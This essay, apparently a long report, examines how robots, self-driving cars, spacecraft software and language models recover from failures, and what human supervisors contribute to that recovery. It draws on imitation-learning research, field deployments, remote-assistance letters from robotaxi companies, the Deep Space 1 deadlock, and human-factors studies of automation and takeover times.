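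Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, proposed a remedy called DAgger, short for Dataset Aggregation:

1. Train the learner on the expert's demonstrations.
2. Let the learner attempt the task, and record the situations it gets into.
3. Ask the expert what to do in each of those situations.
4. Add the answers to the training data, retrain the learner and repeat.

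The learner now practises in the situations that its own mistakes produce. If *ε* is its error rate in those situations, the extra cost is at most *uTε*, where *u* is the most one wrong action can add to the remaining cost if the expert takes over immediately.

If the expert can get back on course within a few steps, *u* is small and DAgger's limit grows only in proportion to the length of the task. With 100 steps, an error rate of 0.1 percent and *u* equal to 3, the limit is 0.3 instead of 10. But after an irreversible mistake, the expert may be unable to do anything useful for the rest of the task. Then *u* can be as large as *T*, and DAgger's guarantee is no better than the original one.

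Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, showed that behaviour cloning can avoid quadratic growth without any corrections. They trained the learner with logarithmic loss, which penalises it for giving a low probability to what the expert did. Their analysis limits the chance that the learner departs from the expert at any point in a run, rather than the error rate per step. The learner's shortfall against the expert then grows at most in proportion to the length of the task. In tests on a simulated walking robot and an Atari game, the shortfall did not grow with length when they kept the total possible reward fixed.

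This result requires an expert who always acts the same way in the same situation, a learner that uses the same model at every step, and a set of candidate models that includes an exact match for the expert. Under those conditions, interactive correction cannot do better in general. If the expert's choices vary at random, quadratic growth can return unless mistakes are recoverable. Foster and colleagues accept that corrections probably help in practice, but say current theory is too coarse to explain why.

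Physical robots often don't meet these conditions. A robot arm chooses from a continuous range of movements, and *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* (2025) shows that imitation errors can then grow exponentially with the length of the task, even if the arm is stable. Demonstrations that cover a wide range of situations can prevent this, and *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning* (2025) recommends them, along with models that commit to several movements at a time.

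Human teachers also make mistakes. According to *Behavior Cloning is Not All You Need* (2026), learning from fixed demonstrations can become exponentially harder as tasks get longer when expert feedback is noisy, while interactive learning avoids this problem. This makes the case for human correction stronger for real robots than Foster and colleagues' main result suggests.

### Scripted recovery in offices and care homes

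Designers can also write recovery behaviours by hand. *The STRANDS Project* (Hawes, Burbridge and colleagues, 2016) describes mobile robots that patrolled offices and guided visitors in a care home for elderly people. Over four deployments, the robots operated for 104 days and travelled 116 kilometres. Their longest continuous run was 28 days.

When a robot could not move on, its software worked through a fixed list of responses. If the robot had no valid path, it waited and tried again, then reversed the way it had come, and finally asked people nearby for help. The table shows how often these attempts worked in 2015. An attempt counted as successful if no other failure followed within one minute or one metre.

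| Problem | Response | Attempts | Successful |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bumper pressed | Ask a person for a push | 325 | 54% |
| No valid path | Retry, reverse, then ask for help | 1,700 | 42% |
| Stuck on carpet | Drive the wheels faster | 263 | 6% |

The robots could make many attempts to recover from one failure, so they eventually recovered from a larger share of their failures than these percentages suggest. Del Duchetto, Kucukyilmaz and Hanheide report in *In-the-Wild Failures in a Long-Term HRI Deployment* that about a third of all failures in STRANDS needed human help after the robot's own attempts had failed. The carpet response did badly even though the software had identified the problem, probably because turning the wheels faster does little when they lack grip.

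Del Duchetto and colleagues recorded similar differences for Lindsey, a guide robot in a museum in Lincoln. After a bumper collision, the robot needed only a gentle push, and it recovered every time someone gave it one. When it lost its position, it asked visitors to have staff return it to its charging station. People helped in 39 of these cases, but the robot found its position before the task ended in only seven.

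The STRANDS list was useful because it dealt with common problems without a full diagnosis, but it could not deal with problems that nobody had put on it. The 28-day run ended when the motors stopped responding to commands, a fault the team later fixed with new motor software.

### Robots that learn to recover

Since 2025, several groups have trained robots on recoveries as well as successful runs. Ordinary demonstrations contain few recoveries. *RaC* (Hu, Wu and colleagues, 2025) found recovery behaviour in only 3.68 percent of the episodes in DROID, a large collection of robot demonstrations. It also reports that the best models for hanging a T-shirt succeeded only about 75 percent of the time after training on more than 5,000 demonstrations.

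In one method, a person takes over when the robot seems about to fail, moves it back to a familiar position, and then completes the current part of the task. DAgger-style correction usually continues from the unfamiliar position. Going back loses some progress, but it is often easier to learn because more than one position will do. For example, a shirt can lie on the table in many ways that allow another attempt, but it has to end up on the hanger in almost exactly one way.

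A robot that can return to the start of a task can try again after a failure. If each attempt succeeds 60 percent of the time, at least one of three attempts will succeed 94 percent of the time, assuming the attempts are independent and the robot always returns to the start. Hu and colleagues tested the method on hanging shirts, sealing lids, packing takeaway boxes and a simulated assembly task. It outperformed the previous best method with a tenth of the data, and the robots that made more recovery attempts succeeded more often.

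Other projects also report large improvements:

- *Recova* (2026) used DAgger to raise a robot's average success rate from 23.8 to 77.5 percent, and separate recovery skills raised it to 87.5 percent. Those skills helped most with stacking rings and packing pencils, where one misplaced piece blocks all the later steps.
- *EgoRecovery* (2026) started with a robot that recovered in 28 of 80 trials. After training on 600 additional demonstrations of recovery by people, it recovered in 60 of 80. The first 100 demonstrations added 17.5 percentage points and the last 100 only 2.5.
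- *π*0.6* (2025) describes a model that learns from its own attempts and from human corrections. This roughly halved the failure rate on some of its hardest tasks, which included folding laundry and making espresso.

Training can also reduce the need for help. As a robot in *Recova* learned to draw a mahjong tile, people took over in seven of eight episodes in the first round of training and in none of the seven episodes in the fourth. This is evidence against premise 3 for familiar tasks, although the robot needed people's help to learn the task.

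Without such training, robots recover much less often. In *Benchmarking Vision-Language-Action Models on SO-101*, Yu and Qiu (2026) tested four models on a cheap robot arm, with 20 trials of each of four tasks. The best model, π0.5, recovered from 31 percent of its failures, and the others from 21, 6 and 3 percent. In one kind of failure, the arm missed an object and then carried on as if it were holding it. The model could not begin to recover because it had not detected the missed grip.

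Learned recovery skills may also not work for new kinds of failure. In *ReCoVLA* (2026), a vision-language model identifies the type of failure and the software calls a recovery skill trained for that type. If the type is missing from the training set, as is most likely with an unexpected disturbance, the software calls no skill and the robot continues with its ordinary behaviour.

### Language models and their own mistakes

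Language models can make more mistakes after seeing their own earlier mistakes. Sinha and colleagues tested this with a task that needed no planning. The model had a list pairing five-letter words with numbers, and on each turn it had to add the number for a given word to a running total. Qwen3-32B almost never made a mistake on the first turn, but within 15 turns it had made at least one in more than half of its runs.

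The researchers then inserted wrong answers into the record of earlier answers. The more they inserted, the less accurate the models were on turn 100. Larger models handled a long record better but were still less accurate when it contained errors. Sinha and colleagues suggest that this happens because language models learn to produce the most likely continuation of a text, and a text full of mistakes is likely to continue with another mistake.

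Versions of Qwen3 that reason before answering did not have this problem. Their accuracy on turn 100 stayed the same even when all the earlier answers were wrong, perhaps because their reasoning did not refer back to those answers. Removing the record also helped models that did not reason.

However, reasoning does not always protect a model. In *Contextual Drag*, Cheng, Zhu and colleagues (2026) gave 11 reasoning models difficult problems together with one or two failed attempts, and told them to check the attempts first. Success rates typically fell by 10 to 20 percentage points. On 13 problems from a 2025 mathematics competition, one failed attempt reduced GPT-5's score from 87.5 to 81.7 percent and that of the much smaller GPT-OSS-20B from 51.9 to 18.8 percent. The two studies' results may differ because Sinha's models saw only wrong totals, while Cheng's read a complete but wrong solution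 to the problem they were solving.

Telling the models that an attempt was wrong did not remove the effect. In a puzzle of combining four numbers to make 24, their new solutions still resembled the failed one in structure. GPT-OSS-20B's accuracy gradually fell when it repeatedly revised its own answers, but rose when it made several fresh attempts and took the most common answer. As with the shirt and the hanger, starting again worked better than continuing from a bad position.

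Models can still recover from many errors. *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026) tested this by inserting a mistake into a model's reasoning on questions it had previously answered correctly, then having it continue from there. The model corrected the mistake in 27 percent of cases and reached the right answer without visibly correcting it in another 45 percent. In the remaining 28 percent, the mistake led to a wrong answer.

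*Amplified Does Not Mean Predictive* (2026) compared reasoning models with models that answer more directly. On some tests, the reasoning models recovered from detected failures two to three times as often. But they recovered from only 23 percent of failures on a set of visual puzzles, and on a logic test called LogiQA2 the more direct models recovered more often. When neither kind of model made a detectable mistake, both were right 96 to 99 percent of the time, so much of the difference between them came from what they did after a mistake.

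The effect may be smaller now, because newer models have replaced most of those in these studies and agents now finish much longer tasks. The frontier models that Cheng and colleagues tested already lost much less accuracy than the small ones.

### Where machines recover by themselves

Some machines recover well without help. Many four-legged robots can regain their footing after a shove, or get up after a fall. *Recovering from External Disturbances in Online Manipulation through State-Dependent Revertive Recovery Policies* (Wu, Luo and colleagues, 2017) reports similar success with a robot arm that people deliberately bumped while it moved objects or opened a drawer. When its sensors detected something abnormal, the arm returned to an earlier step and tried again. It recovered about 88 percent of the time, even after repeated collisions.

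Both kinds of robot can measure the problem directly. A legged robot has sensors for tilt and joint position, and Wu and colleagues' arm measured its own position and the forces on it. Neither needs to identify the cause of a push, because the same response works regardless. The push is usually over by the time recovery begins, and it rarely does permanent damage. Engineers can also simulate thousands of falls by a legged robot, but they cannot easily simulate everything that might happen to a delivery on a city street.

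The arm still depended on people, who had marked by hand which earlier step it should return to from each point in the task. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that it could not handle new scenarios. Its error detector was also switched off while it moved back, so it could not have detected a second problem during that time.

The delivery robot on the thin branch has some of the same advantages. Backing up a metre would often free it, whatever the branch looked like, and it could then look for another path. But if the fork in the branch has jammed against an axle, each further attempt could bend the axle or burn out a motor. The robot would need to diagnose the problem to decide when to stop trying, and a simple reversing routine doesn't do that.

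## What a person contributes to recovery

A supervisor who sees the jammed branch on her screen can stop the robot before a motor burns out. She can also look at the street through another robot's camera, call a colleague who has a saw, or abandon the meal delivery rather than risk bending an axle. Premise 4 is that a person can often notice trouble and recover from it when the machine can't. But her options depend on different advantages, some of which don't require a human.

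### Five contributions

If the robot would recover just as well with a second machine that had the human supervisor's information, equipment and permissions, then the help it needed did not have to come from a person.

A system rarely needs a person to get a wider view of its situation. *Transparency in Robot Autonomy* (Veloso, 2017) describes the CoBots, four robots that ran errands in an office building at Carnegie Mellon University. When one CoBot found a blocked corridor on a route that another was about to take, it reported the blockage, and the scheduling software sent the second robot another way.

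Background knowledge is a harder case. The supervisor knows that twigs bend and the thick end of a branch does not. A large model trained on images and text can supply this information too, so a second machine might well give the same advice. But if both machines were trained on similar data, they may also make the same mistake, much as the three sensors on the Chicago delivery robot failed together. A person also makes mistakes, but is less likely to make the same ones.

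Other tools include a telephone, diagnostic software and an account with a towing company. A company could give a software agent all of these, and the main obstacle would be trusting the agent to use them.

Physical help requires a person or a machine at the site. The helper is usually a person, because few machines can climb over a wall, saw through a branch and carry the pieces away in a street that nobody has prepared for them.

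Finally, a person contributes the authority to bend a rule or accept a risk. The company forbids its robots to drive on the road, but the supervisor may let one use three metres of gutter. The company could let software do the same whenever no car is within 50 metres, but that would be another written rule with gaps, and the supervisor can judge cases its writers did not foresee. The company could also let the software use its own judgment, but somebody would still have to decide how much discretion it gets and answer for the results. Authority therefore differs from the other four contributions, because a machine does not gain it simply by becoming more capable.

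### From an answer to a rescue

Forms of help also differ in how much control passes from the machine to the person. The table starts with the least.

| Form of help | What the person does | Who controls the movement | Example with the branch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answering a question | Supplies a fact | The machine | She confirms that the obstacle is only twigs |
| Approving a plan | Accepts or rejects the machine's proposal | The machine | The robot proposes the gutter and she agrees |
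| Suggesting a path | Proposes a different route | The machine | She draws a path down the driveway |
| Takeover | Steers and brakes | The person, from a distance | She drives the robot round the branch |
| Physical rescue | Moves the machine or the obstacle | The person, on the spot | Her colleague throws the branch over the wall |

A person can answer a robot's question in a few seconds with little training, while a physical rescue may take an hour and a van. But the easier forms of help require the robot to do more. A robot that asks whether it may drive over twigs has already detected a problem and narrowed it down to one question. If the real problem is a broken wheel, a correct answer about the twigs won't help. A physical rescue works even if the robot has detected nothing, provided that somebody finds it.

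### What seven companies told a senator

In February 2026, US Senator Edward Markey asked seven developers of self-driving vehicles what their remote staff do. Their replies cover every form of help in the table.

Aurora, which operates driverless trucks, lets people only advise its trucks. Interiano (2026) explains in *Aurora Responses to Request for Information* that a truck might ask for human judgment about an unusual road closure, but it acts on a suggestion only if it can find a safe way to do so. If nobody responds, the truck should make a safe manoeuvre by itself, such as pulling off the freeway.

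Waymo's cars send a question to a human agent when a situation is ambiguous, sometimes even when the software could confidently proceed without an answer. The simplest requests ask whether a car is empty or clean, and the more complex ones ask for a path round an obstacle. According to Waymo's letter, an answer takes "a matter of seconds" on average, and the car stays in control of the driving throughout. The car usually resolves the question before the agent replies.

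The car may also reject an agent's suggestion. In one of Waymo's examples, an agent suggested a path, but the car waited because a cyclist was about to enter that path. Once the road was clear, the car backed up to make space and rejoined traffic along a path the agent proposed.

Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026), a blog post from the same day as the letter, stresses that the service does not rely on remote drivers. But Waymo has built a tool that comes close to remote driving. If a car has stopped partly in a lane of a fast road, a specially trained agent can prompt it to move onto the shoulder at 2 mph, with the steering at a fixed angle. As of February 2026, Waymo had never used this tool outside training.

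If one of Motional's cars meets unusual traffic controls in a busy pick-up area, it stops and sends a remote agent a description of the scene and a proposed plan. The agent can approve the plan or suggest another, such as two lane changes to get past the queue. The car checks its surroundings again before it moves. If remote help doesn't work, the car stays where it is, and Motional may send staff. The company also turns plans that people have reviewed into training data, so some of the agents' background knowledge can pass to the cars. It reports that its cars need much less help with stationary obstacles than they used to.

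At May Mobility, agents can approve manoeuvres that would take a car outside its "pre-approved driving behavior". The car may already have worked out what to do, in which case the person mainly gives permission. Permission is also the human contribution that a company can most easily replace, since it can change its own rules so that the cars no longer need approval.

Tesla's operators have the most control. They can advise a car, change its path, restart its systems or nudge it a short distance forwards or backwards. If all of that fails, they may drive it, according to Tesla's letter. They can take over only when the car is stationary or moving at 2 mph or less, and its software limits them to 10 mph. Tesla says remote driving lets an operator quickly move a car out of a bad position without waiting for an emergency worker or a member of staff to reach it.

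### Can a car reject bad advice?

*Remote Back Seat Operators*, a report from the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey, questions the companies' account of who is in charge. Every company claimed that its vehicles would ignore dangerous advice, but the report cites a federal investigation which found that a Waymo had illegally passed a school bus after relying on wrong information from a remote agent.

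Both accounts can be right, because a car's ability to reject advice depends on what it needed help with. The car in Waymo's example had detected the cyclist, so it could determine that the agent's path was unsafe at that moment. But a car often requests help because its own data is inconclusive. If it can't determine whether a bus's stop sign applies, it has little basis for rejecting a wrong answer.

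Letting the car refuse remote advice is a good defence against advice that would cause a collision the car can detect, but it does little to protect against factual mistakes. Remote help is valuable because it adds information the car lacks, so the car can't always check whether that information is correct.

### How much delay matters

The senator also asked how long a signal takes to travel between a vehicle and its remote staff. The figures below come from the companies' letters and their answers to follow-up questions. A dash means neither the letters nor the report gives a figure.

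| Company | Usual one-way delay | Worst case |
|---|---|---|
| May Mobility | 100–140 ms | 500 ms |
| Waymo, staff in the United States | 150 ms | – |
| Waymo, staff in the Philippines | 250 ms | – |
| Nuro | 200 ms | – |
| Motional | 300 ms from car to person, 80 ms back | – |
| Zoox | – | 333 ms |
| Aurora | – | – |
| Tesla | – | – |

Markey's office considers these differences a safety risk. It argues that every millisecond can matter when a vehicle in danger needs guidance, and that each company has in effect set its own limit. The companies reply that the vehicle avoids collisions by itself and that their staff only give advice.

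The companies have the better argument about advice. Suppose an agent takes five seconds to look at a scene and answer. Using Waymo's staff in the Philippines instead of those in the United States adds a tenth of a second in each direction, or about 4 percent in total. Advice can still be out of date when it arrives, but most of the delay is the person's thinking time, so a faster network would hardly help.

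Delay matters much more when a person drives the car remotely than when they only assist it. The senator's report cites research suggesting that a delay of 300 milliseconds can make remote driving dangerous, but it found no research or federal standard that sets a limit for remote assistance. At 10 mph, a car travels 1.3 metres in 300 milliseconds, enough to hit a kerb or a pedestrian's foot. Tesla's delay matters most because it is the only one of the seven companies that lets its staff drive remotely, but it disclosed neither its usual delay nor its worst. It wrote that its system checks the connection quality before accepting commands.

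Markey's office found that no federal standards governed remote assistance. In July, Pho (2026) reported in *Federal lawmaker steps in after S.F. Waymo fiascos* on a later federal proposal to keep robotaxis from blocking emergency workers.

### The number that nobody gave

All seven companies refused to disclose how often their vehicles receive help. Waymo and Tesla cited trade secrets, and Nuro cited security and confidentiality. May Mobility added that the figures change quickly and that companies measure them differently, so a comparison could mislead.

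Waymo also argued that the number of requests is a poor measure of how well its cars drive, since the cars resolve most requests before anybody answers. That objection is fair, but Markey had also asked what share of sessions led to human input that changed the vehicle's driving plan. That figure would exclude the requests Waymo considers unimportant, and none of the companies provided it.

Whether frequent help would undermine the companies' claims about autonomy, as Markey's office concludes, depends on the kind of help. A car may drive very well alone but often need someone to check whether a passenger has left a bag behind. A car that rarely needs help but cannot move until somebody takes over has a more serious limitation. Outsiders would learn much more from separate counts for each kind of help than from a single total.

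Waymo's other figures put a rough upper limit on how much time its agents could spend helping. About 70 agents were on duty at any time, and the cars drove more than four million miles a week, which works out to at most about ten seconds of agent time per mile. The agents presumably spent some of that time waiting for requests. This is too little time for constant remote driving, but the agents could still have given either a little help or quite a lot.

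The letters explain how people can help but give almost no evidence of how often recovery depends on that help. Research robots provide better evidence, because their builders published what went wrong.

### Asking passers-by

The CoBots could carry things in baskets but had no arms, so they asked people to press lift buttons for them. They could also ask for help when their software could not confidently determine where they were or what to do next. Rosenthal, Biswas and Veloso (2010) had proposed this as a symbiotic arrangement, in which people make up for a robot's limitations and the robot does useful things for them in return. In Zilberstein's terms, the CoBots were type II systems, because their plans included steps that a person would carry out.

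In Rosenthal and Veloso's *Mobile Robot Planning to Seek Help with Spatially-Situated Tasks*, a robot at the lift first asked anyone who was already there, since pressing one more button took that person almost no effort. If the hall was empty, it could travel to an office and bring somebody back. It chose whom to ask by how far away they were, how busy they were likely to be and how recently it had asked them before. Robots that did this finished their tasks four minutes sooner on average than robots that waited at the lift. In another version, a robot that had waited too long emailed its developers to say where it was and why it was stuck.

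In one two-week trial, a single CoBot completed 140 tasks, 66 of which involved the lift, so nearly half the tasks depended on somebody pressing a button. This is strong evidence that the robot needed help, but weak evidence that it needed a human, because an arm would have let it press the button itself and a lift that accepted radio commands would have removed the need to.

Better software for estimating position reduced how often operators had to intervene, but it could not help the robot press a button. The new method, which made better use of objects missing from the map, raised the average distance between interventions from 4.8 to 8.1 kilometres. On a floor with a large atrium, where people often moved the furniture, the distance rose from 0.6 to 4.4 kilometres.

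The CoBots also had unusually good helpers. The robots worked in a building that housed computer scientists, and more than 100 of its occupants had signed up to use them. Pressing a button is also easy to explain and get right, while helping a lost robot find its position is harder, as the museum guide robot Lindsey showed. A passer-by can reach things for a robot almost anywhere, but usually lacks the knowledge and tools for a more difficult repair.

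### Skilled operators who made mistakes

The DARPA Robotics Challenge, a competition run by the American military's research agency, tested remote operators with months of practice in 2015, who controlled robots in a mock disaster zone. Robohub's *DARPA Robotics Challenge leaves brilliant PR legacy* reports that each of the 23 teams in the finals had an hour for eight tasks, and that the organisers degraded communications for much of that time to imitate a real disaster. The tasks included driving a car, opening a door, turning a valve and using a drill.

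*What Happened at the DARPA Robotics Challenge, and Why?*, by Atkeson, Babu and colleagues, describes robots that were all partly autonomous and partly remote-controlled. On most teams, an operator marked an object, such as a valve, in the robot's camera picture or laser scan. The robot's software often refined the object's position and size, then planned the robot's movements and kept its balance. When everything went to plan, marking objects was typically the operator's only job.

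When something went wrong, the operators wanted more control and a quick way to switch between levels of it. At the highest level they selected a task. Below that they could set its speed, choose a grip or a foothold, move a hand in a straight line, or move a single joint. According to The Robot Report, the second-placed team, IHMC, used a range of levels like this, and a person took control when the robot was stuck or about to run into problems. *Analysis of human–robot interaction at the DARPA Robotics Challenge Finals* (Norton, Ober and colleagues, 2017) found that teams in the finals tended to do better when they balanced the operator's abilities with the robot's.

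Each of the top six teams also had at least one major operator error that led to a fall, a long delay, a reset or a failed task. Atkeson and colleagues entered the contest believing that the robots were the main problem. Afterwards they concluded that the operators were responsible for the robots' good performance but also for many failures, and that reducing operator errors was the most cost-effective way to improve results. They blamed time pressure in particular for the errors.

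This evidence limits premise 4 but doesn't refute it. Operators' errors are easy to count because a robot fell or a task failed. But nobody ran the same robots without operators, so there is no count of the failures that operators prevented. The robots of 2015 could probably have done very little alone. Much of the evidence also comes from the teams' own reports, and Atkeson and colleagues were competitors.

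Their own robot shows how a machine and a person can share a recovery. Its software estimated the forces between the robot and its surroundings, and froze the robot if it seemed to be pushing itself off balance. When the robot nearly pushed itself over during the drilling task, the software stopped it, and the operator then manually moved it back to a stable position. The software handled detection and stopping because both had to happen quickly, and the operator took over once there was time to think.

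A robot that fell usually needed physical help from people on the spot, and none of the two-legged robots that fell got up again. People can give that help in an office corridor but not in a building full of radiation. Atkeson and colleagues argue that a disaster robot is useless if people have to enter the danger zone to rescue it. By that standard, they judged that only two of the teams that tried every task, one of them their own, would have been useful in a real disaster.

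### A deadlock in deep space

Physical rescue was also impossible for Deep Space 1, a NASA spacecraft millions of miles from Earth. *Validating the DS1 Remote Agent Experiment* (Nayak, Bernard and colleagues, 1999) describes an experiment in May 1999 in which an AI program called Remote Agent took control of the spacecraft. The program made its own plans, carried them out and diagnosed faults in the spacecraft.

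The experiment began on Monday 17 May. Engineers had simulated a camera switch stuck on, and Remote Agent made a new plan that left the camera running. It later started the spacecraft's ion engine. At about seven on Tuesday morning, ground staff realised that Remote Agent had not commanded the engine to stop. Most of the program was still working normally and the spacecraft was in no apparent danger, but the plan had stopped advancing.

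The staff sent low-level commands to find out more, then ended the experiment. By late afternoon they had found the cause, a deadlock in which two parts of the program were each waiting for a signal that only the other could send.

Havelund, Lowry and colleagues, in *Formal Analysis of the Remote Agent Before and After Flight*, explain how such an error arises, using one of the same form from another part of the program:

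1. A process checks whether anything has changed.
2. It finds nothing new and decides to sleep until a signal arrives.
3. Before it falls asleep, something changes and another process sends the signal.
4. The first process has already made its check, so it misses the signal and goes to sleep anyway.

The usual remedy is to put both the check and the decision to sleep in a critical section, a stretch of code that no other process can interrupt. The programmers had left this out. The omission mattered only with extremely unlikely timing, and the deadlock had not appeared in about 3,000 runs on the ground.

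Remote Agent handled all four failures that engineers simulated, including a faulty sensor and a thruster that would not open. Those were faults in the spacecraft, which the program had a model of. The deadlock, however, was in the part of the program that carried out plans. That part would also have had to carry out any repair, so help had to come from outside it.

Not every part of the recovery required a person. A simple timer could have detected that the engine had run too long, and either the ground staff or the spacecraft's own fault protection could switch off Remote Agent with a single command. JPL's *Remote Agent Experiment Meets All Objectives* (1999), a press release from the laboratory that managed the mission, reports that Remote Agent also supplied a list of possible causes. Nayak and colleagues' account attributes the diagnosis more to the engineers who queried the program.

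Software could also help to find the bug. In 1997, before the 1999 flight, Havelund and colleagues had found the similar error with a model checker, a program that tries every possible order of events. After the flight, they tested whether they could find the new bug without talking to the team that had fixed it. They read the code, picked out a suspicious part and rewrote it in a simpler form, and their tool then exposed the deadlock. People still had to choose where to look and prepare the code. A current coding agent could plausibly do much of this work, so the case is stronger evidence for premise 4 in 1999 than for a permanent need for human diagnosis.

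Engineers on the ground wrote a correction for the bug and, in about ten hours overnight, designed and tested a new six-hour experiment to cover the remaining 30 percent of their objectives. The project's managers approved the experiment but refused to send the correction, because they thought it had not been tested enough and that the deadlock was very unlikely to happen again in six hours. The engineers prepared a procedure in case it did.

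The second run, on Friday, completed the remaining objectives with the bug still in the program. A machine could have estimated the risk of a second deadlock and perhaps the risk of a faulty correction. But the spacecraft was due to meet an asteroid in July, and the managers were responsible for deciding which risk to take.

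## Why a person kept in reserve may fail

The engineers who found the deadlock on Deep Space 1 knew its software well, and the spacecraft was in no apparent danger while they looked. Few supervisors of semi-autonomous systems have both advantages. Premise 5 requires that a person learns of the trouble in time and can act. Even a skilled supervisor who is awake and on duty may be unable to act, often partly because of the automation itself.

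### The ironies of automation

Bainbridge (1983), in *Ironies of Automation*, gave the classic argument for this. She was a psychologist writing mainly about industrial plants, where a computer runs the process and an operator steps in if something goes wrong. By an irony she meant a result that is the direct opposite of what people would expect. Her main argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Designers automate the tasks they know how to automate and leave the operator the rest.
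2. What remains is mostly watching the automatic system and taking over when it fails.
3. Taking over requires manual skill, knowledge of how the process behaves, and an up-to-date picture of what it is doing.
4. People gain and keep these abilities by running the process.
5. The computer now runs the process.

The operator therefore loses practice at the job just as the job is reduced to its hardest parts.

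Manual skill fades without use. Experienced operators can change a plant's output smoothly with few adjustments, while beginners overshoot the new level and then overcorrect. An expert who has spent years watching a computer run the plant may control it like a beginner, and may not be able to tell whether the output is swinging because of a fault or because of their own corrections.

Knowledge fades too, and people learn how a process behaves mainly by acting on it and seeing the result. Bainbridge mentioned a concern that the automated plants of her time depended on the skills of former manual operators, and that later generations would not have those skills. Keeping track of the current state of the process is even harder. Manual operators might arrive 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for what the process was doing, but an operator who must act within seconds of an alarm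 has no time for that.

People also struggle to monitor an automatic system. Bainbridge cited experiments showing that even highly motivated people cannot keep their attention for more than about half an hour on a display where very little happens. Making operators keep a log doesn't solve this, because people can write down numbers without noticing what they are. And if a company installed the computer because it makes better decisions than people do, its operators can hardly check those decisions as they happen, which Bainbridge called "an impossible task".

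Training helps, but nobody can simulate an unknown fault. Operators can practise general strategies for unfamiliar faults, yet companies often train them to follow written procedures and then rely on them to think for themselves when the procedures don't cover a fault. *The ironies of 'human factors'* (Hollnagel and Dekker, 2024) applies Bainbridge's idea to training, procedures and design, which can worsen the problems they are meant to solve.

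Her argument is strongest when the process is fast and cannot simply stop, as with an aircraft in flight. She recommended automatic shutdown where stopping is simple and cheap. She also concluded that people can be impressive problem solvers when they are not under time pressure. The supervisor of a delivery robot has time to study the picture and ask a colleague if the robot has stopped beside a garden wall, but not if it is halfway across a road.

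A large fleet can also keep its supervisors in practice. At Baemin in Seoul, interventions per delivery have fallen by roughly the same factor as the number of robots per operator has risen. If each robot makes about as many deliveries as before, an operator still handles roughly as many interventions a day. But better software probably removes the easy interventions first, so operators may get plenty of practice but little on the easy cases that would prepare them for the hard ones.

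### Out of the loop

A person is out of the loop when they have lost track of the situation, or lost skill, because a machine has been doing the work. Endsley and Kiris (1995) tested this with a navigation task in which an expert system helped people make decisions. The experiment varied how much control participants kept. When the expert system failed, they had to continue without it.

People with lower situation awareness, or a poorer grasp of what was happening and what would happen next, took longer to decide what to do after the failure. The amount of awareness they lost depended heavily on how much control they had kept. Endsley and Kiris concluded that the most likely cause of the loss was a change from active to passive processing of information. Someone who approves a route may see the same map as someone who plans one, but has less reason to work out how the roads connect.

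The reported harm was a delay, which matters only when time is short. Thirty extra seconds would hardly affect a cold meal but could be fatal in a cockpit. The experiment also used only one task, so it could not show how general the effect was.

### Routine gains and losses after a failure

In 2014, Onnasch and colleagues pooled 18 experiments that each compared at least two degrees of automation. They counted a system as more automated if it did more of the work at one stage or took over a later stage. The stages, in order, were collecting information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out. Many of the experiments did not report effect sizes, so the researchers used rank correlations. A correlation of 1 means a measure rose with every increase in automation, and −1 means it fell every time.

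| Measure | Experiments | Average correlation with automation |
|---|---|---|
| Performance while the automation worked | 16 | +0.51 |
| Manual performance after it failed | 9 | −0.34 |
| Situation awareness | 11 | −0.29 |
| Workload as people reported it | 12 | −0.24 |

With more automation, routine work tended to improve and feel easier, but people tended to do worse when they had to take over. Onnasch and colleagues call this the lumberjack effect, because taller trees fall further.

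More automation reduced situation awareness in five experiments, had no effect on it in four and increased it in two. *Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload* (1999) describes one of those last two, in which people also reported a higher workload with more automation.

The trade-off looked much sharper in six experiments where automation went from analysing information to choosing actions. The correlation with performance after a failure was −0.90. Choosing an action may keep people more engaged than reading an analysis does. However, only two of the six experiments appear to have measured performance after a failure, so the correlation is weak evidence.

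Rank correlations also give the direction of an effect but not its size. Suppose more automation saves 10 seconds on each of 999 routine deliveries but adds 10 minutes to the one that goes wrong. The company saves 9,990 seconds and loses 600, so it should still automate, unless the extra 10 minutes would leave a passenger in a burning car.

Fourteen of the 18 experiments used students as participants. Jamieson and Skraaning doubt that such results can predict how people will perform in complex workplaces, which they think differ in kind from simple systems. They would rather build knowledge from observations of real settings. Their objection makes it risky to apply the correlations to a power station or a taxi fleet, but it gives no reason to think professionals are immune.

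### How quickly drivers take over

Researchers have measured the return to manual control most often in cars. In conditionally automated driving, the car drives itself and the person may look away, but must take over when the system requests it. Takeover time is usually measured from the request, or from the event that makes a takeover necessary, to the driver's first deliberate input, such as steering or braking.

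*Determinants of take-over time from automated driving* (Zhang, de Winter and colleagues, 2019) collected 520 average takeover times from 129 experiments with 4,556 participants. The averages ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds. Their mean was 2.72 seconds, during which a car at 120 km/h travels about 90 metres.

The table shows how some conditions changed the average within the same experiments.

| Comparison | Change in average takeover time |
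|---|---|
| Longer rather than shorter time available | +1.35 s |
| Holding a device such as a phone | +1.33 s |
| Eyes closed beforehand rather than alert | +1.19 s |
| Second takeover rather than first | −1.00 s |
| Sound rather than only a visual warning | −1.41 s |

The figures for closed eyes and sound come from five or fewer experiments each. The researchers found no consistent effect of age, perhaps because older drivers took over promptly out of caution.

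A driver who takes over slowly may have been able to do it faster. The longest average takeover time came from an experiment with a 60-second countdown, where nobody had to hurry. Drivers with more time can check their mirrors and adjust their seats before they take control. A fast takeover may be a bad one, because drivers under pressure sometimes brake or steer too hard.

Average response time is a poor guide to safety because late responses cause the crashes. Suppose drivers' response times follow a lognormal distribution, which has a long tail of slow responses, with a mean of 2.7 seconds and a standard deviation of 1.3 seconds. Out of 1,000 drivers, about 57 would need more than five seconds, ten more than seven, and one more than ten. Zhang and colleagues warn that their analysis cannot establish how much time is safe, since a crash may involve an extreme case such as a sleeping driver.

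Several features of the experiments probably make drivers look better at taking over than they would be in a real emergency. Many participants took over more than once, and practice made them about a second faster, but a real emergency may be a driver's first takeover in months. The averages also left out people who never responded. On the other hand, nearly all the experiments used simulators, where drivers may feel less urgency because they cannot get hurt.

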